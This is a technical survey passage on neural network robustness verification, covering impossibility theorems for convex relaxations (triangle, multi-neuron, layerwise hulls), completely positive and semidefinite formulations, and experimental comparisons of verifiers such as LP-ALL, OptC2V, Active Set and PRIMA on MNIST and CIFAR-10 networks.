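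which reaches 1.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. At that point v is 0 and so is the ReLU's true output, but the triangle allows 0.5.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, by Maximilian Baader and colleagues, proves that no choice of network avoids the error for the maximum of two inputs. Every finite ReLU network that computes this function has some input box on which the linear program over all triangles gives an inexact bound. Since the triangle is the tightest relaxation of a single ReLU, the theorem covers every single-neuron relaxation.

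The proof zooms in on the diagonal x₁ = x₂. A finite network cuts the plane into finitely many regions, and within each region no ReLU switches on or off. It is therefore possible to choose a point on the diagonal, and a small box around it, so that every ReLU is either stable on the box or switches exactly on the diagonal. Because all the unstable ReLUs switch on the same line, a single ReLU and a linear term can replace them. Baader and colleagues show that this replacement never loosens the triangle bounds. What remains is a network of the form

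b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + α max(x₁ − x₂, 0),

and the only network of this form that computes the maximum is the one above. Its bound is inexact, so the original network's bound, which is at least as loose, is inexact too.

However, the error may be very small. On a square box of side s centred on the diagonal, the simple network's bound exceeds the true maximum by s/2, and the box in the proof can be tiny. Baader and colleagues also cite an earlier, more positive theorem. For any continuous function and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function so that even the network's interval bounds are within the tolerance of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box. The width of these networks grows without limit as the tolerance shrinks, so the theorem has little practical use.

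The impossibility result also holds only when the bounds must be exact on every box. For a single box known in advance, clipping the network's output can make the bounds exact. The maximum never exceeds 1 on [0, 1]², so replacing the output t by 1 − max(1 − t, 0) changes nothing there. Interval arithmetic bounds t to [0, 2] but the clipped output to [0, 1], which is its exact range.

For functions of one variable, the relaxations do better. The table shows whether a ReLU network can compute every piecewise linear function of a given kind with exact bounds on every input box:

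| Kind of function | Intervals | DeepPoly | Triangles | Joint hull of a layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable, monotone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One variable, convex | no | yes | yes | yes |
| One variable, any | no | open | open | yes |
| Two variables, convex and monotone | no | no | no | yes for the maximum |

The entries for one variable come from Baader and colleagues, who also found a difference between DeepPoly and triangles that the table does not show. A convex function with n linear pieces has n − 1 kinks, and a network can produce each kink with a ReLU that opens to the left or to the right, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ networks for the same function. Triangles are exact for all of them, but DeepPoly with its lower line fixed at y ≥ 0 is exact for only one if a piece of the function is flat.

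### What a joint relaxation has to include

k-ReLU does not improve the bound of 1.5. It groups unstable neurons, and this network has only one, so its group constraints are just the triangle. The same applies to PRIMA's group constraints. The useful relation is between the unstable ReLU and x₂, which reaches the output through a stable neuron.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2026), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, therefore consider a stronger relaxation, M₁. It takes the convex hull of all of a layer's inputs together with the output of one ReLU. Here the layer's inputs are a = x₁ − x₂ and b = x₂. The input box requires both b and a + b to lie in [0, 1]. With c = max(a, 0), the hull of all points (a, b, c) is a tetrahedron with four faces:

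- c ≥ 0 and c ≥ a, the lower sides of the triangle;
- c ≤ a + b;
- c ≤ 1 − b.

The network outputs c + b, and the last inequality bounds this by 1, which is exact.

The same argument works for any number of inputs if the network computes the maximum step by step, as max(max(x₁, x₂), x₃) and so on. After each step, the intermediate result and the remaining inputs again vary independently over a box, so no error carries over.

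More generally, a joint hull is exact for every network with one hidden layer. The output of such a network is a linear function of the hidden neurons, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. The last column of the table has a "yes" for every function of one variable because one hidden layer is enough to compute any of them.

### Hulls of one layer at a time

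Mao and colleagues define P₁ as the tightest relaxation that works layer by layer. Given the convex set of values that reaches a layer, P₁ computes the exact convex hull of the layer's inputs and outputs and passes the resulting set of outputs to the next layer. k-ReLU and PRIMA use looser versions of P₁'s constraints.

A network with one input x in [−2, 2] is enough to show that P₁ can fail. Let its first hidden layer compute

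h₁ = max(x, 0) and h₂ = max(−x, 0).

At least one of h₁ and h₂ is always 0, so the reachable points (h₁, h₂) form an L, from (0, 2) down to (0, 0) and across to (2, 0). The convex hull of the L is the triangle with these three corners. It contains (1, 1), halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), although no input produces that point.

Let the rest of the network compute

g = |h₁ − 1| + |h₂ − 1|,

with two ReLUs for each absolute value. For every real input, one of h₁ and h₂ is 0, so one of the two terms is 1 and g is at least 1. At the spurious point (1, 1), g is 0. P₁ therefore gives a lower bound of 0 where the true minimum is 1, and it cannot prove, for example, that the output always exceeds 0.5.

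Adding more constraints to the later layers cannot fix this. Once a layer passes on a set that contains (1, 1), every sound relaxation of the later layers must allow the output they compute at (1, 1). Mao and colleagues state this as a lemma. If a network applies f₁ and then f₂, the lower bound from P₁ is at most the minimum of f₂ over the convex hull of f₁'s outputs.

Their first main theorem is that for every input polytope and every T > 0, there is a ReLU network for which the lower bound from P₁ is at least T below the true minimum, and another for which the upper bound is at least T above the true maximum. This follows from scaling the example, since multiplying the output weights by T raises the true minimum to T and leaves the bound at 0. When there are several inputs, a first affine layer can discard all but one of them.

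Scaling enlarges the network's true outputs along with the error, so this theorem looks stronger than it is. Mao and colleagues therefore also prove a version for relative error, in which the computed output range can be any number of times wider than the true one. Another small network shows how this can happen. It has the same first layer, and its remaining layers compute min(h₁, h₂) as h₁ − max(h₁ − h₂, 0). The output is 0 for every x because h₁ or h₂ is always 0. At (1, 1), however, the minimum is 1, so P₁ gives the range [0, 1] instead of the single value 0.

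The theorems also apply to sigmoid, tanh and every other non-polynomial activation function. Networks with these activations can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, so they can approximate constructions of the same kind.

### Hulls of several layers at a time

In the example, the spurious point arises because P₁ discards x after the first layer. A relaxation that spans several layers could keep it. Mao and colleagues write P_r for the relaxation that computes the exact hull of every r consecutive layers, counting affine maps and ReLUs as separate layers. If r equals the total number of layers, L, the hull covers the network's inputs and outputs together, so the bounds are exact.

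The second main theorem shows that a relaxation over a fixed share of the layers, such as 90%, is not always enough. For every fraction α below 1 and every T > 0, there is a network with L layers for which a relaxation over αL consecutive layers (rounded down, but at least one) has an error of at least T.

The proof pads the network with identity layers, which pass their inputs on unchanged. The example has five layers: two that produce h₁ and h₂, and three that compute g from them. If the relaxation spans 90% of the layers, inserting 55 identity layers between the two parts gives a network of 60 layers, of which the relaxation spans 54. No stretch of 54 consecutive layers reaches from the first part into the second, so the only information that passes between them is the convex set of possible values of (h₁, h₂). This set contains (1, 1), so the lower bound is again at most 0.

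Padding also increases the number of layers that the relaxation covers, but the number of identity layers grows faster. If the original network has L₀ layers, a padded network with at least (L₀ + 1)/(1 − α) layers has more identity layers than the relaxation covers.

These networks show that no fraction below 1 guarantees exact bounds, but they pose no practical problem because a verifier could delete the identity layers before it starts. The theorem fixes the relaxation first and then constructs a network for which its bounds are not exact, and this network may be much deeper than the original. For any given network, a hull over all of its layers is still exact. Computing that hull directly is at least as hard as solving the verification problem, because the exact bounds can be read off it.

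### A convex program that is exact

Mao and colleagues call their result a universal convex barrier. It applies to relaxations that span a fixed number or a fixed fraction of the layers. For these, their conference poster correctly concludes that convex relaxations "cannot be complete verifiers even with arbitrary computational resources". The conclusion does not extend to every convex optimisation problem that a verifier could solve. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) gives one that is exact for every ReLU network on a bounded input polytope.

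They describe each ReLU with two non-negative numbers, where λ⁺ is its output and λ⁻ is its output minus its input. An input of 3 gives the pair (3, 0), and an input of −2 gives (0, 2). The condition λ⁺λ⁻ = 0 captures the on–off behaviour of the ReLU exactly. This condition is not linear, so the program introduces a large matrix with an entry for the product of each pair of variables in the network. The condition is linear in these entries, since it only requires certain ones to be zero.

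The matrix must also be consistent with real products of non-negative numbers, so Brown and colleagues require it to be completely positive. This means that it is a sum of terms zzᵀ, where z is a vector with no negative entries. Together with the other constraints, this requirement makes the matrix a weighted average of genuine runs of the network. An average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it, so the program's minimum is the true minimum.

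The set of completely positive matrices is convex, but even checking whether a matrix belongs to it is NP-hard. The completely positive program therefore moves the difficulty of verification into a single constraint without removing it. A convex formulation can thus give exact bounds and still be hard to solve.

Relaxing that constraint gives a problem that a solver can handle in polynomial time. The relaxed version requires only that the matrix Z is positive semidefinite (vᵀZv ≥ 0 for every vector v) and has no negative entries. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) tested this relaxation on 100 small ReLU networks, and the bounds matched the exact answer in 95% of the queries. The matrix has a row and a column for every variable, so its size grows quadratically with the network, and standard solvers soon become too slow. The paper's method replaces the matrix with a product of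 two much thinner ones, and its running time grew roughly linearly with network size in the paper's tests. The resulting problem is no longer convex, so the solver may stop at a local minimum, which is not a valid bound. The method therefore includes a separate step that tries to certify that the minimum is global.

### Splitting the input

A verifier can also recover exactness by dividing the input set into pieces and applying P₁ to each. Mao and colleagues prove that this works if every piece is a convex polytope whose image is still convex at the input to each ReLU layer and at the output. P₁ then adds no spurious points because the sets it approximates are already convex.

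For the network that computes g, it is enough to split the input range into two pieces at x = 0. For x ≥ 0, the L shrinks to the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), and for x ≤ 0, it shrinks to the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2). Both segments are convex, and P₁ finds the true minimum of 1 on each.

Such a division always exists. Wherever all ReLUs keep the same on-off pattern, the network is affine, and affine maps turn convex polytopes into convex polytopes. The verifier therefore needs at most one piece for each pattern that occurs on the input set, and it may need fewer. The network for g has four patterns, because its ReLUs switch at x = −1, 0 and 1.

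Mao and colleagues compare relaxations by the number of pieces, which they call partition complexity. The maximum of d inputs, computed step by step, has 2ᵈ⁻¹ patterns on [0, 1]ᵈ. With any single-neuron relaxation, branch and bound has to visit all of them to get exact bounds, because fixing one ReLU leaves a maximum of d − 1 numbers, which triangles still cannot bound exactly. With 31 inputs, there are about a billion subproblems. P₁ needs one piece, and the number of constraints it adds grows only linearly with d.

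Interval arithmetic cannot prove the exact maximum even if the verifier splits the input into finitely many boxes. However finely it divides [0, 1]², one box has its upper corner at (1, 1). If x₂ ranges over [q, 1] in that box, interval arithmetic bounds x₂ by 1 and x₁ − x₂ by 1 − q, so its upper bound is 2 − q. This exceeds the true maximum of 1 for every q < 1.

Branch and bound with a single-neuron relaxation needs at least as many subproblems as there are patterns if the verifier keeps splitting until no unstable neuron is left. Mao and colleagues consider this case in their proof, but they state that the bound always holds. It fails for a single ReLU on [−1, 1], which has two patterns but whose triangle relaxation gives the exact output range of [0, 1] without a split.

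Using fewer pieces also does not necessarily save time, according to their poster, because each piece may take much longer to bound. It does save time for the maximum, because the number of pieces falls exponentially while the work per piece grows only polynomially.

### Changing the network

Another way to get exact bounds is to replace the network with an equivalent one that is easier to relax. Mao and colleagues state that for every network and every input polytope, another network computes the same function on that polytope and has bounds that P₁ can compute exactly. They build it by widening every hidden layer of the original network with neurons that copy the inputs. They argue that P₁ can then compute the hull of the whole function because the last hidden layer contains the inputs.

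However, copies alone do not improve the lower bound on g. With a copy of x, the network's first hidden layer outputs triples (h₁, h₂, x), whose convex hull contains (1, 1, 0), the midpoint of (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, −2). The later layers still compute g from h₁ and h₂ and return 0 at this point, so the lower bound remains 0. The lemma about f₁ and f₂ gives the same conclusion because it also applies to the widened network.

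The statement itself remains true, because clipping the original network's output gives a suitable network. Let m and M be the true minimum and maximum of the original network on the polytope. Raising every output below m to m and lowering every output above M to M leaves the function unchanged on the polytope, and even interval arithmetic then bounds it exactly. But this construction requires knowing m and M, which the verifier is supposed to compute, so it is no use as a verification method.

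Clipping also shows that, for one fixed input set, such a network exists for both single-neuron and multi-neuron relaxations. The two differ when the same network must have exact bounds on every box. No network that computes the maximum of two numbers has such bounds under the triangle relaxation, but x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0) has them under M₁. This matters for training because a verifier usually has to check one network around many inputs. A training method could in principle look for networks that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds well, including some that compute functions for which no network has exact single-neuron bounds on every box.

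### Consequences for trained networks

The impossibility results all prove that certain networks exist. For each relaxation, Mao and colleagues design later layers that take their lowest value at a spurious point. They do not measure how often trained networks behave similarly or how large the resulting errors are.

There is some reason to expect errors of this kind in practice. Ordinary training evaluates the later layers only at points that real inputs produce, so it does not control their values elsewhere. The verifier minimises the margin over the whole relaxation, so spurious points can lower the minimum it finds. How far they lower it depends on the weights and cannot be inferred from a theorem about specially built networks.

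A robustness proof also needs only a positive lower bound, not an exact one. If the output layer of the network for g added 0.5, its true minimum would be 1.5 and the bound from P₁ would be 0.5. The error would be the same, but the verifier could prove that the output is always positive. Whether a tighter relaxation is worth the extra computation therefore depends on how many inputs' bounds it would raise from below zero to above zero.

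The theorem does not support the practical advice on Mao and colleagues' poster, where they write that the barrier "discourages sacrificing computational efficiency for improved precision beyond current methods". The barrier applies to intervals, triangles, PRIMA and P₁ alike, so it cannot show how much a verifier gains by moving from one to another. That gain can be exponential, as it is for the maximum of d numbers.

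*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes multi-neuron relaxations as a way around the single-neuron barrier that significantly increases running time. This is compatible with the universal barrier, because joint inequalities can remove some errors even if others remain. To limit the running time, the paper proposes adding multi-neuron bounds for only a small, heuristically chosen set of neurons.

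PRIMA's shortfall on a trained network has two possible sources: the gap between P₁ and the true bound, which the theorems address, and the gap between PRIMA and P₁, which comes from small groups, octahedral inputs and approximate hulls. More computing could in principle close only the second gap. It is hard to say how much each contributes, because P₁ is infeasible to compute for layers of realistic width. For single-neuron relaxations, Salman and colleagues used enough computing to measure the corresponding limit on trained networks.

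## Experiments on the limit of neuron-by-neuron relaxation

A verifier that relaxes each neuron separately can fail because the relaxation is too loose or because the verifier solves it only approximately to save time. In 2019, Salman and colleagues separated these causes by exactly solving the linear program over all triangles on trained networks, which took more than 22 CPU-years.

### One relaxation solved three ways

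Their framework covers every method that replaces each activation, on its interval, by a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound, including DeepZ, DeepPoly, CROWN and Fast-Lin. Other verifiers of the time worked on the dual problem, which attaches a multiplier to each constraint to penalize violations. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the margin. Salman and colleagues proved that the best multipliers give exactly the minimum of the relaxed problem, and that the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem has the same optimal value. Therefore, for ReLU networks, none of these methods can give a tighter bound than the optimum of the linear program over triangles.

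The experiments compare three ways of approaching this limit:

- LP-GREEDY, an algorithm by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, sets the multipliers by a formula, both for the neurons' intervals and for the margin.
- LP-LAST keeps those intervals but solves the final linear program exactly.
- LP-ALL also solves a linear program for each interval bound, so it reaches the limit.

Salman and colleagues estimate that LP-ALL needs about 10,000 linear programs per image for a network of 10,000 neurons. If each program takes ten seconds, ten images take about 11 days on one machine. They solved around 100 million programs in total on a cluster of 1,000 machines. Their code did not exploit stable neurons, so part of the computing time comes from the implementation.

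The first experiment used the MNIST test set and two small fully connected designs, one with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one with a single hidden layer of 500. At this size, a mixed-integer solver with an hour per input can decide many cases exactly. Salman and colleagues trained the networks in three ways: ordinarily, on adversarial examples, or with Wong and Kolter's bound as part of the training objective. The table converts their error figures into certified accuracy, in per cent:

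| Hidden layers and training | ε | LP-GREEDY | LP-ALL | Mixed-integer solver | Empirical upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 100, ordinary | 0.02 | 64.9 | 73.6 | 86.5 | 89.9 |
| 2 × 100, ordinary | 0.03 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 79.6 |
| 2 × 100, adversarial | 0.03 | 86.6 | 90.0 | 94.2 | 95.8 |
| 2 × 100, adversarial | 0.1 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 65.6 | 84.1 |
| 1 × 500, adversarial | 0.1 | 32.5 | 39.9 | 69.2 | 88.5 |
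| 2 × 100, with the bound | 0.1 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 86.6 |
| 2 × 100, with the bound | 0.3 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 40.2 | 42.7 |

For the adversarially trained network with two hidden layers at ε = 0.1, solving the relaxation exactly raised certified accuracy by about ten percentage points. The mixed-integer solver then proved another 27 points of the test set robust, and no verifier within the framework could have certified those inputs. Approximate solving therefore lost much less precision than the relaxation itself. It is not known how many of the inputs between 65.6% and 84.1% are robust.

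In the network with a single hidden layer, the joint convex hull of that layer gives exact bounds, so a verifier that could compute it would certify at least the 69.2% that the mixed-integer solver did. The 29-point gap between that figure and LP-ALL's comes entirely from relaxing the 500 ReLUs one at a time, not from depth.

The limit depends on the network as well as the relaxation, since networks trained with the bound behave differently. At ε = 0.3, LP-ALL came within 0.4 points of the exact answer and closed nearly the whole gap left by LP-GREEDY, but this network misclassifies 39% of unaltered images. At ε = 0.1, where the network misclassifies 4%, LP-ALL improved on LP-GREEDY by only one point, but LP-GREEDY was already within four points of the exact answer.

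In the second experiment, Salman and colleagues compared the largest radius each method could certify with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. They included convolutional networks with on the order of 10,000 ReLUs, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On MNIST networks trained on adversarial examples, LP-ALL's radius fell short of the attack's by a median of 33% with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, 64% with nine layers of 100, and 79% with nine layers of 500, where LP-GREEDY's shortfall was 85%. Making a convolutional network eight times as wide increased LP-ALL's shortfall from 38% to 56%, while doubling the number of convolutional layers hardly changed it. On CIFAR-10, the shortfall ranged from 25% to 52%.

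These figures suggest that the triangle relaxation gets worse as networks grow, but they are weaker evidence than the certified accuracies. They come from ten images per dataset, and without an exact solver, some of the shortfall may be due to the attack. The search for LP-LAST's and LP-ALL's radii stopped at a tolerance of 5% of LP-GREEDY's radius, so it could miss small improvements.

The experiments keep the relaxation fixed, so they isolate the effect of solving it better. They do not test branching, relaxations that join several neurons, or images larger than CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixels. The running times were measured in 2019 with an open-source solver on ordinary processors. Faster hardware would reduce the 22 CPU-years but would not raise LP-ALL's certified accuracy, because the optimum of each linear program does not depend on the machine.

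### Joining each ReLU to its affine layer

The triangle describes a ReLU's output in terms of the weighted sum v that it receives. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) use the separate inputs to that sum instead. They still relax one ReLU at a time, but they take the convex hull of all points (x, y) with y = max(w·x + b, 0), where x ranges over a box.

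For the network x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0), which computes the larger of two numbers, this hull is the tetrahedron that M₁ gives, so the bound is exact. In terms of x₁ and x₂, the tetrahedron's upper inequalities are y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ 1 − x₂. The upper side of the triangle is the average of these two bounds, so the triangle is looser wherever they differ.

With more inputs, the number of inequalities explodes. For an unstable ReLU with d non-zero weights, it is at least d and can reach ⌈d/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈d/2⌉ objects from d. For d = 100, that is about 5 × 10³⁰. A verifier can still use them, because it needs only those that the current solution violates. Given a candidate point (x, y), the tightest inequality at x comes from the following steps:

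1. Call the end of each input's range that makes v smaller its low end, Lᵢ, and the other its high end, Uᵢ. Compute how far xᵢ lies from the low end, as a fraction of the range.
2. Put all inputs at their high ends. Move them to their low ends one by one, smallest fraction first, until the next move would make v negative.
3. Let I be the set of inputs moved, h the next input in line, and ℓ the value of v at that stage. The inequality is y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(x_h − L_h)/(U_h − L_h), where the sum runs over I.

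In the example, the triangle's spurious solution was x₁ = x₂ = 1 with y = 0.5. Here x₂ is at its low end, the value that makes v smallest, and x₁ is at its high end. The procedure moves x₂ first, which lowers v from 1 to 0, and stops because moving x₁ would lower v to −1. This gives y ≤ 1 − x₂, which forces y to 0 when x₂ = 1 and so removes the spurious solution. Sorting the fractions takes O(n log n) time for n inputs, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also give a linear-time version.

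They built two verifiers on this routine. OptC2V solves the linear program over triangles, adds the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron, and solves again, for three rounds per bound. FastC2V needs no solver. It runs DeepPoly's substitution back to the input, reconstructs a value for every neuron, replaces upper lines that the routine finds to be too loose, and repeats the substitution once. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested both on up to 1,000 images per network, with these numbers certified and mean seconds per image:

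| Network | DeepPoly | Triangle LP | FastC2V | OptC2V | Attack finds no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100, ε = 0.026 | 160 (0.7 s) | 201 (51 s) | 279 (8.7 s) | 429 (137 s) | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200, ε = 0.015 | 259 (5.6 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 392 (57 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 911 |
| MNIST, ConvBig, ε = 0.3 | 652 (7.4 s) | 743 (25 s) | 691 (16 s) | 771 (102 s) | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall, ε = 2/255 | 359 (2.8 s) | 373 (38 s) | 390 (15 s) | 398 (105 s) | 482 |

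The experiment on the 9 × 200 network repeats Salman and colleagues' comparison on a larger network and adds a tighter relaxation. The full triangle program took about 500 times as long as DeepPoly and certified 48 more images. The tighter relaxation took 1.2 times as long as the triangle program and certified another 221. FastC2V certified more images than the triangle program on six of the study's seven networks, and took less time on all of them. The exception was ConvBig, which had been trained for certification. On that network, OptC2V took four times as long as the triangle program.

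OptC2V also certified more images than kPoly on five of the seven networks, although kPoly relaxes groups of neurons jointly. Grouping neurons is therefore only one way to get past the triangle limit. On the 9 × 200 network, however, OptC2V took almost an hour per image and still left undecided 383 of the 911 images on which the attack had failed.

### Solving the tighter program on GPUs

Much of that hour went to a general-purpose solver that computed bounds on a CPU, one neuron at a time. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with two methods that consist mostly of matrix operations GPUs do well. Both work on the dual of an equivalent relaxation. Every choice of dual multipliers gives a valid bound, so the methods can stop at any time.

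The exponentially many inequalities are difficult to handle because they need exponentially many multipliers. The Active Set method starts with only the multipliers for the triangle relaxation. Every few hundred steps it finds the most violated inequalities and adds their multipliers, so its memory use grows with the number added. The Saddle Point method changes the multipliers of only one inequality per neuron at each step and stores running sums instead of individual multipliers. Its memory use grows only linearly with the number of neurons, but it needs more steps to become competitive.

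On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, Active Set gave better bounds on average than the commercial solver Gurobi with one added inequality per neuron, and took about a twentieth of the time. Even on a CPU, Active Set gave better bounds than Gurobi in less time, so the gain did not come from the GPU alone.

De Palma and colleagues then used these bounds inside branch and bound, on three CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 to 6,756 ReLUs and 100 properties each. Each property concerned one wrong class, and the time limit was one hour. To save time, the combined versions use triangle bounds on a subproblem unless they estimate that tighter ones will repay their cost. These are the averages for the smallest network:

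| Bounds used in the search | Seconds | Subproblems | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles only, GPU | 827 | 68,582 | 19% |
| Triangles and Active Set, 100 steps | 415 | 10,449 | 7% |
| Triangles and Active Set, 600 steps | 360 | 4,806 | 6% |
| Triangles and Active Set, 1,650 steps | 463 | 7,485 | 6% |
| Triangles and one added inequality, Gurobi | 949 | 1,572 | 15% |

A moderate amount of tightening halved the time, but 1,650 steps took longer than 600 on all three networks. On one of the larger networks, even 600 steps took longer than 100. The properties were all true, and their radii had been tuned to make them difficult for an earlier verifier, so the percentages do not estimate certified accuracy on ordinary test images.

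### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations lie outside Salman and colleagues' framework and can relate all the neurons of a layer to one another. They use a matrix of products like the one in the completely positive program, but require only that it be positive semidefinite. They are often tighter than the triangles, but Salman and colleagues point out that the triangle can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron. Later semidefinite verifiers also include the triangle's inequalities.

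The matrix makes this approach slow, because each iteration of a standard interior-point solver takes time that grows with the cube of the number of neurons. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026), Boyer, Rambour and colleagues re-ran the formulation that Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues introduced in 2018. On a 64-core machine, it took an average of 1.9 hours per MNIST image for a network with nine layers of 100 neurons, and 13.6 hours for one with nine layers of 200. Doubling the width multiplied the time by about seven, close to the factor of eight expected from cubic growth.

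Splitting the matrix into smaller ones, each covering two consecutive layers, reduced these times to 9 and 15 minutes. This version certified 41 of 96 images on the narrower network and 56 of 100 on the wider one. Adding further inequalities made it 7 and 13 times slower without certifying more images on either network.

Boyer and colleagues' own method handles all the wrong classes in one program and removes neurons that are always on. On the wider network it certified 71 images at 84 minutes each, but on the narrower one it certified only 25. It helps most when there are many classes. For a small network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the older methods took 20 and 26 hours on one image, while the new one averaged 35 minutes.

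The doubly non-negative relaxation in *(DNN)^2* (August 2026) is tighter still, because it also forbids negative entries in the matrix. Zhang and colleagues tested it on networks of different widths and depths and found it exact in all but two instances. These networks were untrained, with random weights and two inputs, and the basic example had one hidden layer of ten neurons. Whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on larger, trained networks is an open question.

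To measure running time, Zhang and colleagues used a toy network with k hidden layers of k neurons each, all weights equal to 1, and a single allowed input. The standard solver ran out of memory at k = 11, which is 121 hidden neurons. Their factorised method scaled much better, except for the check that its minimum is global. This check searches for multipliers that make a certain matrix positive semidefinite, and in these experiments it was a semidefinite program as large as the original. The linear growth in running time therefore applies only to finding a candidate bound, and they leave a scalable check to future work.

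*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) handled a much larger network by using semidefinite programming only to derive a formula that tightens CROWN's linear bounds. The formula adds one parameter per layer, so the verifier never has to store the large matrix. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, it certified 63.5% of the test images at 73 seconds each, while α-CROWN certified 2.5%. Part of this gap reflects α-CROWN's poor performance, since multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants (the most each layer can stretch a distance) certified 47.5% in negligible time.

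The result applies to a different kind of perturbation, in which the Euclidean length of the whole change is limited instead of the change to each pixel. The allowed inputs then form a ball, and ordinary bound propagation encloses it in a box whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, where n is the number of input values. SDP-CROWN avoids this enlargement. When each pixel has its own limit, the allowed inputs already form a box, so this enlargement does not occur at the input.

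## Experiments with PRIMA: inputs certified, time spent and network size

PRIMA certified 612 of 1,000 test images, in under seven minutes each, on the MNIST network where OptC2V certified 528 and took almost an hour per image. Müller and colleagues published this result in January 2022 at POPL, a programming languages conference, along with tests on networks of 510 to 107,496 neurons. PRIMA certified more inputs than the earlier multi-neuron verifiers on every network. How close it came to the upper bound depended more on how a network was trained than on its size.

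### Results on ReLU networks

For most ReLU networks, Müller and colleagues took the first 1,000 images of the MNIST or CIFAR-10 test set and tried to certify every image that the network classified correctly. They used groups of three neurons. They analyzed the fully connected networks on a 20-core Intel Xeon processor with 100 GB of memory. For the convolutional networks, they used an Intel i9 desktop processor with 64 GB of memory and an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, which computed the first, DeepPoly-style bounds. In both cases, the commercial solver Gurobi solved the linear programs on the processor.

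The networks come from Singh and colleagues. Müller and colleagues renamed the 6 × 100 and 9 × 200 networks from earlier papers to 5 × 100 and 8 × 200 because they have only five and eight hidden layers. The table gives the number of images certified, with the mean seconds per correctly classified image in parentheses. "Provable" training means that the training objective includes a verifier's bound. The DeepPoly figures are from Singh and colleagues, and the rest are from the POPL version of the PRIMA paper.

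| Network and training | Neurons | ε | DeepPoly | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | Empirical upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5 × 100, ordinary | 510 | 0.026 | 160 (0.3) | 441 (307) | 429 (137) | 510 (159) | 842 |
| MNIST 8 × 100, ordinary | 810 | 0.026 | 182 (0.4) | 369 (171) | 384 (759) | 428 (301) | 820 |
| MNIST 5 × 200, ordinary | 1,010 | 0.015 | 292 (0.5) | 574 (187) | 601 (403) | 690 (224) | 901 |
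| MNIST 8 × 200, ordinary | 1,610 | 0.015 | 259 (0.9) | 506 (464) | 528 (3,451) | 612 (395) | 911 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, ordinary | 3,604 | 0.12 | 158 (3) | 347 (477) | 436 (55) | 640 (51) | 733 |
| MNIST ConvBig, provable | 48,064 | 0.3 | 711 (21) | 736 (40) | 771 (102) | 775 (5.5) | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, adversarial | 4,852 | 2/255 | 359 (4) | 399 (86) | 398 (105) | 458 (16) | 481 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig, adversarial | 62,464 | 2/255 | 421 (43) | 459 (346) | – | 482 (128) | 550 |
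| CIFAR-10 ResNet, provable | 107,496 | 8/255 | 243 (12) | 245 (91) | – | 248 (1.9) | 248 |

PRIMA certified 44 to 204 more images than the better of kPoly and OptC2V on the five ordinarily trained networks, and 3 to 59 more on the other four.

The times are harder to compare because they come from different machines. OptC2V's code was not public, so Müller and colleagues took its times from the paper by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues. The kPoly times in the PRIMA paper are identical to those Singh and colleagues measured in 2019 on other processors. Much of PRIMA's apparent speed-up over kPoly on the ResNet, which is almost 50-fold, has nothing to do with convex hulls. DeepPoly alone took 12 seconds on that network in 2019, over six times as long as the whole of PRIMA took with a GPU. In the reported times, kPoly was still faster than PRIMA on the 8 × 100 and 5 × 200 networks, and OptC2V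 was faster on the 5 × 100 network.

The counts are also uncertain by a few images. *Precise Multi-Neuron Abstractions for Neural Network Certification* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of the same work, reports 624 certified images for the 8 × 200 network instead of the published 612, and 598 for MNIST ConvSmall instead of 640. The figures for the 5 × 100 network are the same in both versions. For the ResNet, the preprint gives 249 certified images and an upper bound of 290, which is the number of images the network classifies correctly. The published upper bound is 248. If both versions used the same images and network, at least one image has both a robustness proof and a counterexample, so one of the two must be wrong. PRIMA's leads of three images on the ResNet and four on MNIST ConvBig therefore mean little, but its leads on the ordinarily trained networks are too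 large for such errors to explain.

### What the group constraints contribute

These counts reflect PRIMA's refinement steps as well as its group constraints. On fully connected networks, PRIMA narrowed the neurons' intervals with a mixed-integer program for the second ReLU layer and linear programs for later layers. On convolutional networks, it exactly encoded some neurons in the last one or two layers.

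Müller and colleagues tested these parts separately on the 5 × 100 network and the first 100 MNIST images. The network classifies 99 of the images correctly, but 9 of those have known counterexamples, so no sound verifier can certify more than 90.

| Group constraints | Narrower intervals | Last two layers exact | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (triangles only) | no | no | 21 | 2.6 |
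| triples from sets of 20 | no | no | 28 | 6.5 |
| triples from sets of 100 | no | no | 28 | 16.6 |
| groups of four from sets of 20 | no | no | 28 | 54 |
| triples from sets of 20, overlap 2 | no | no | 28 | 68 |
| none (triangles only) | linear programs | no | 27 | 24 |
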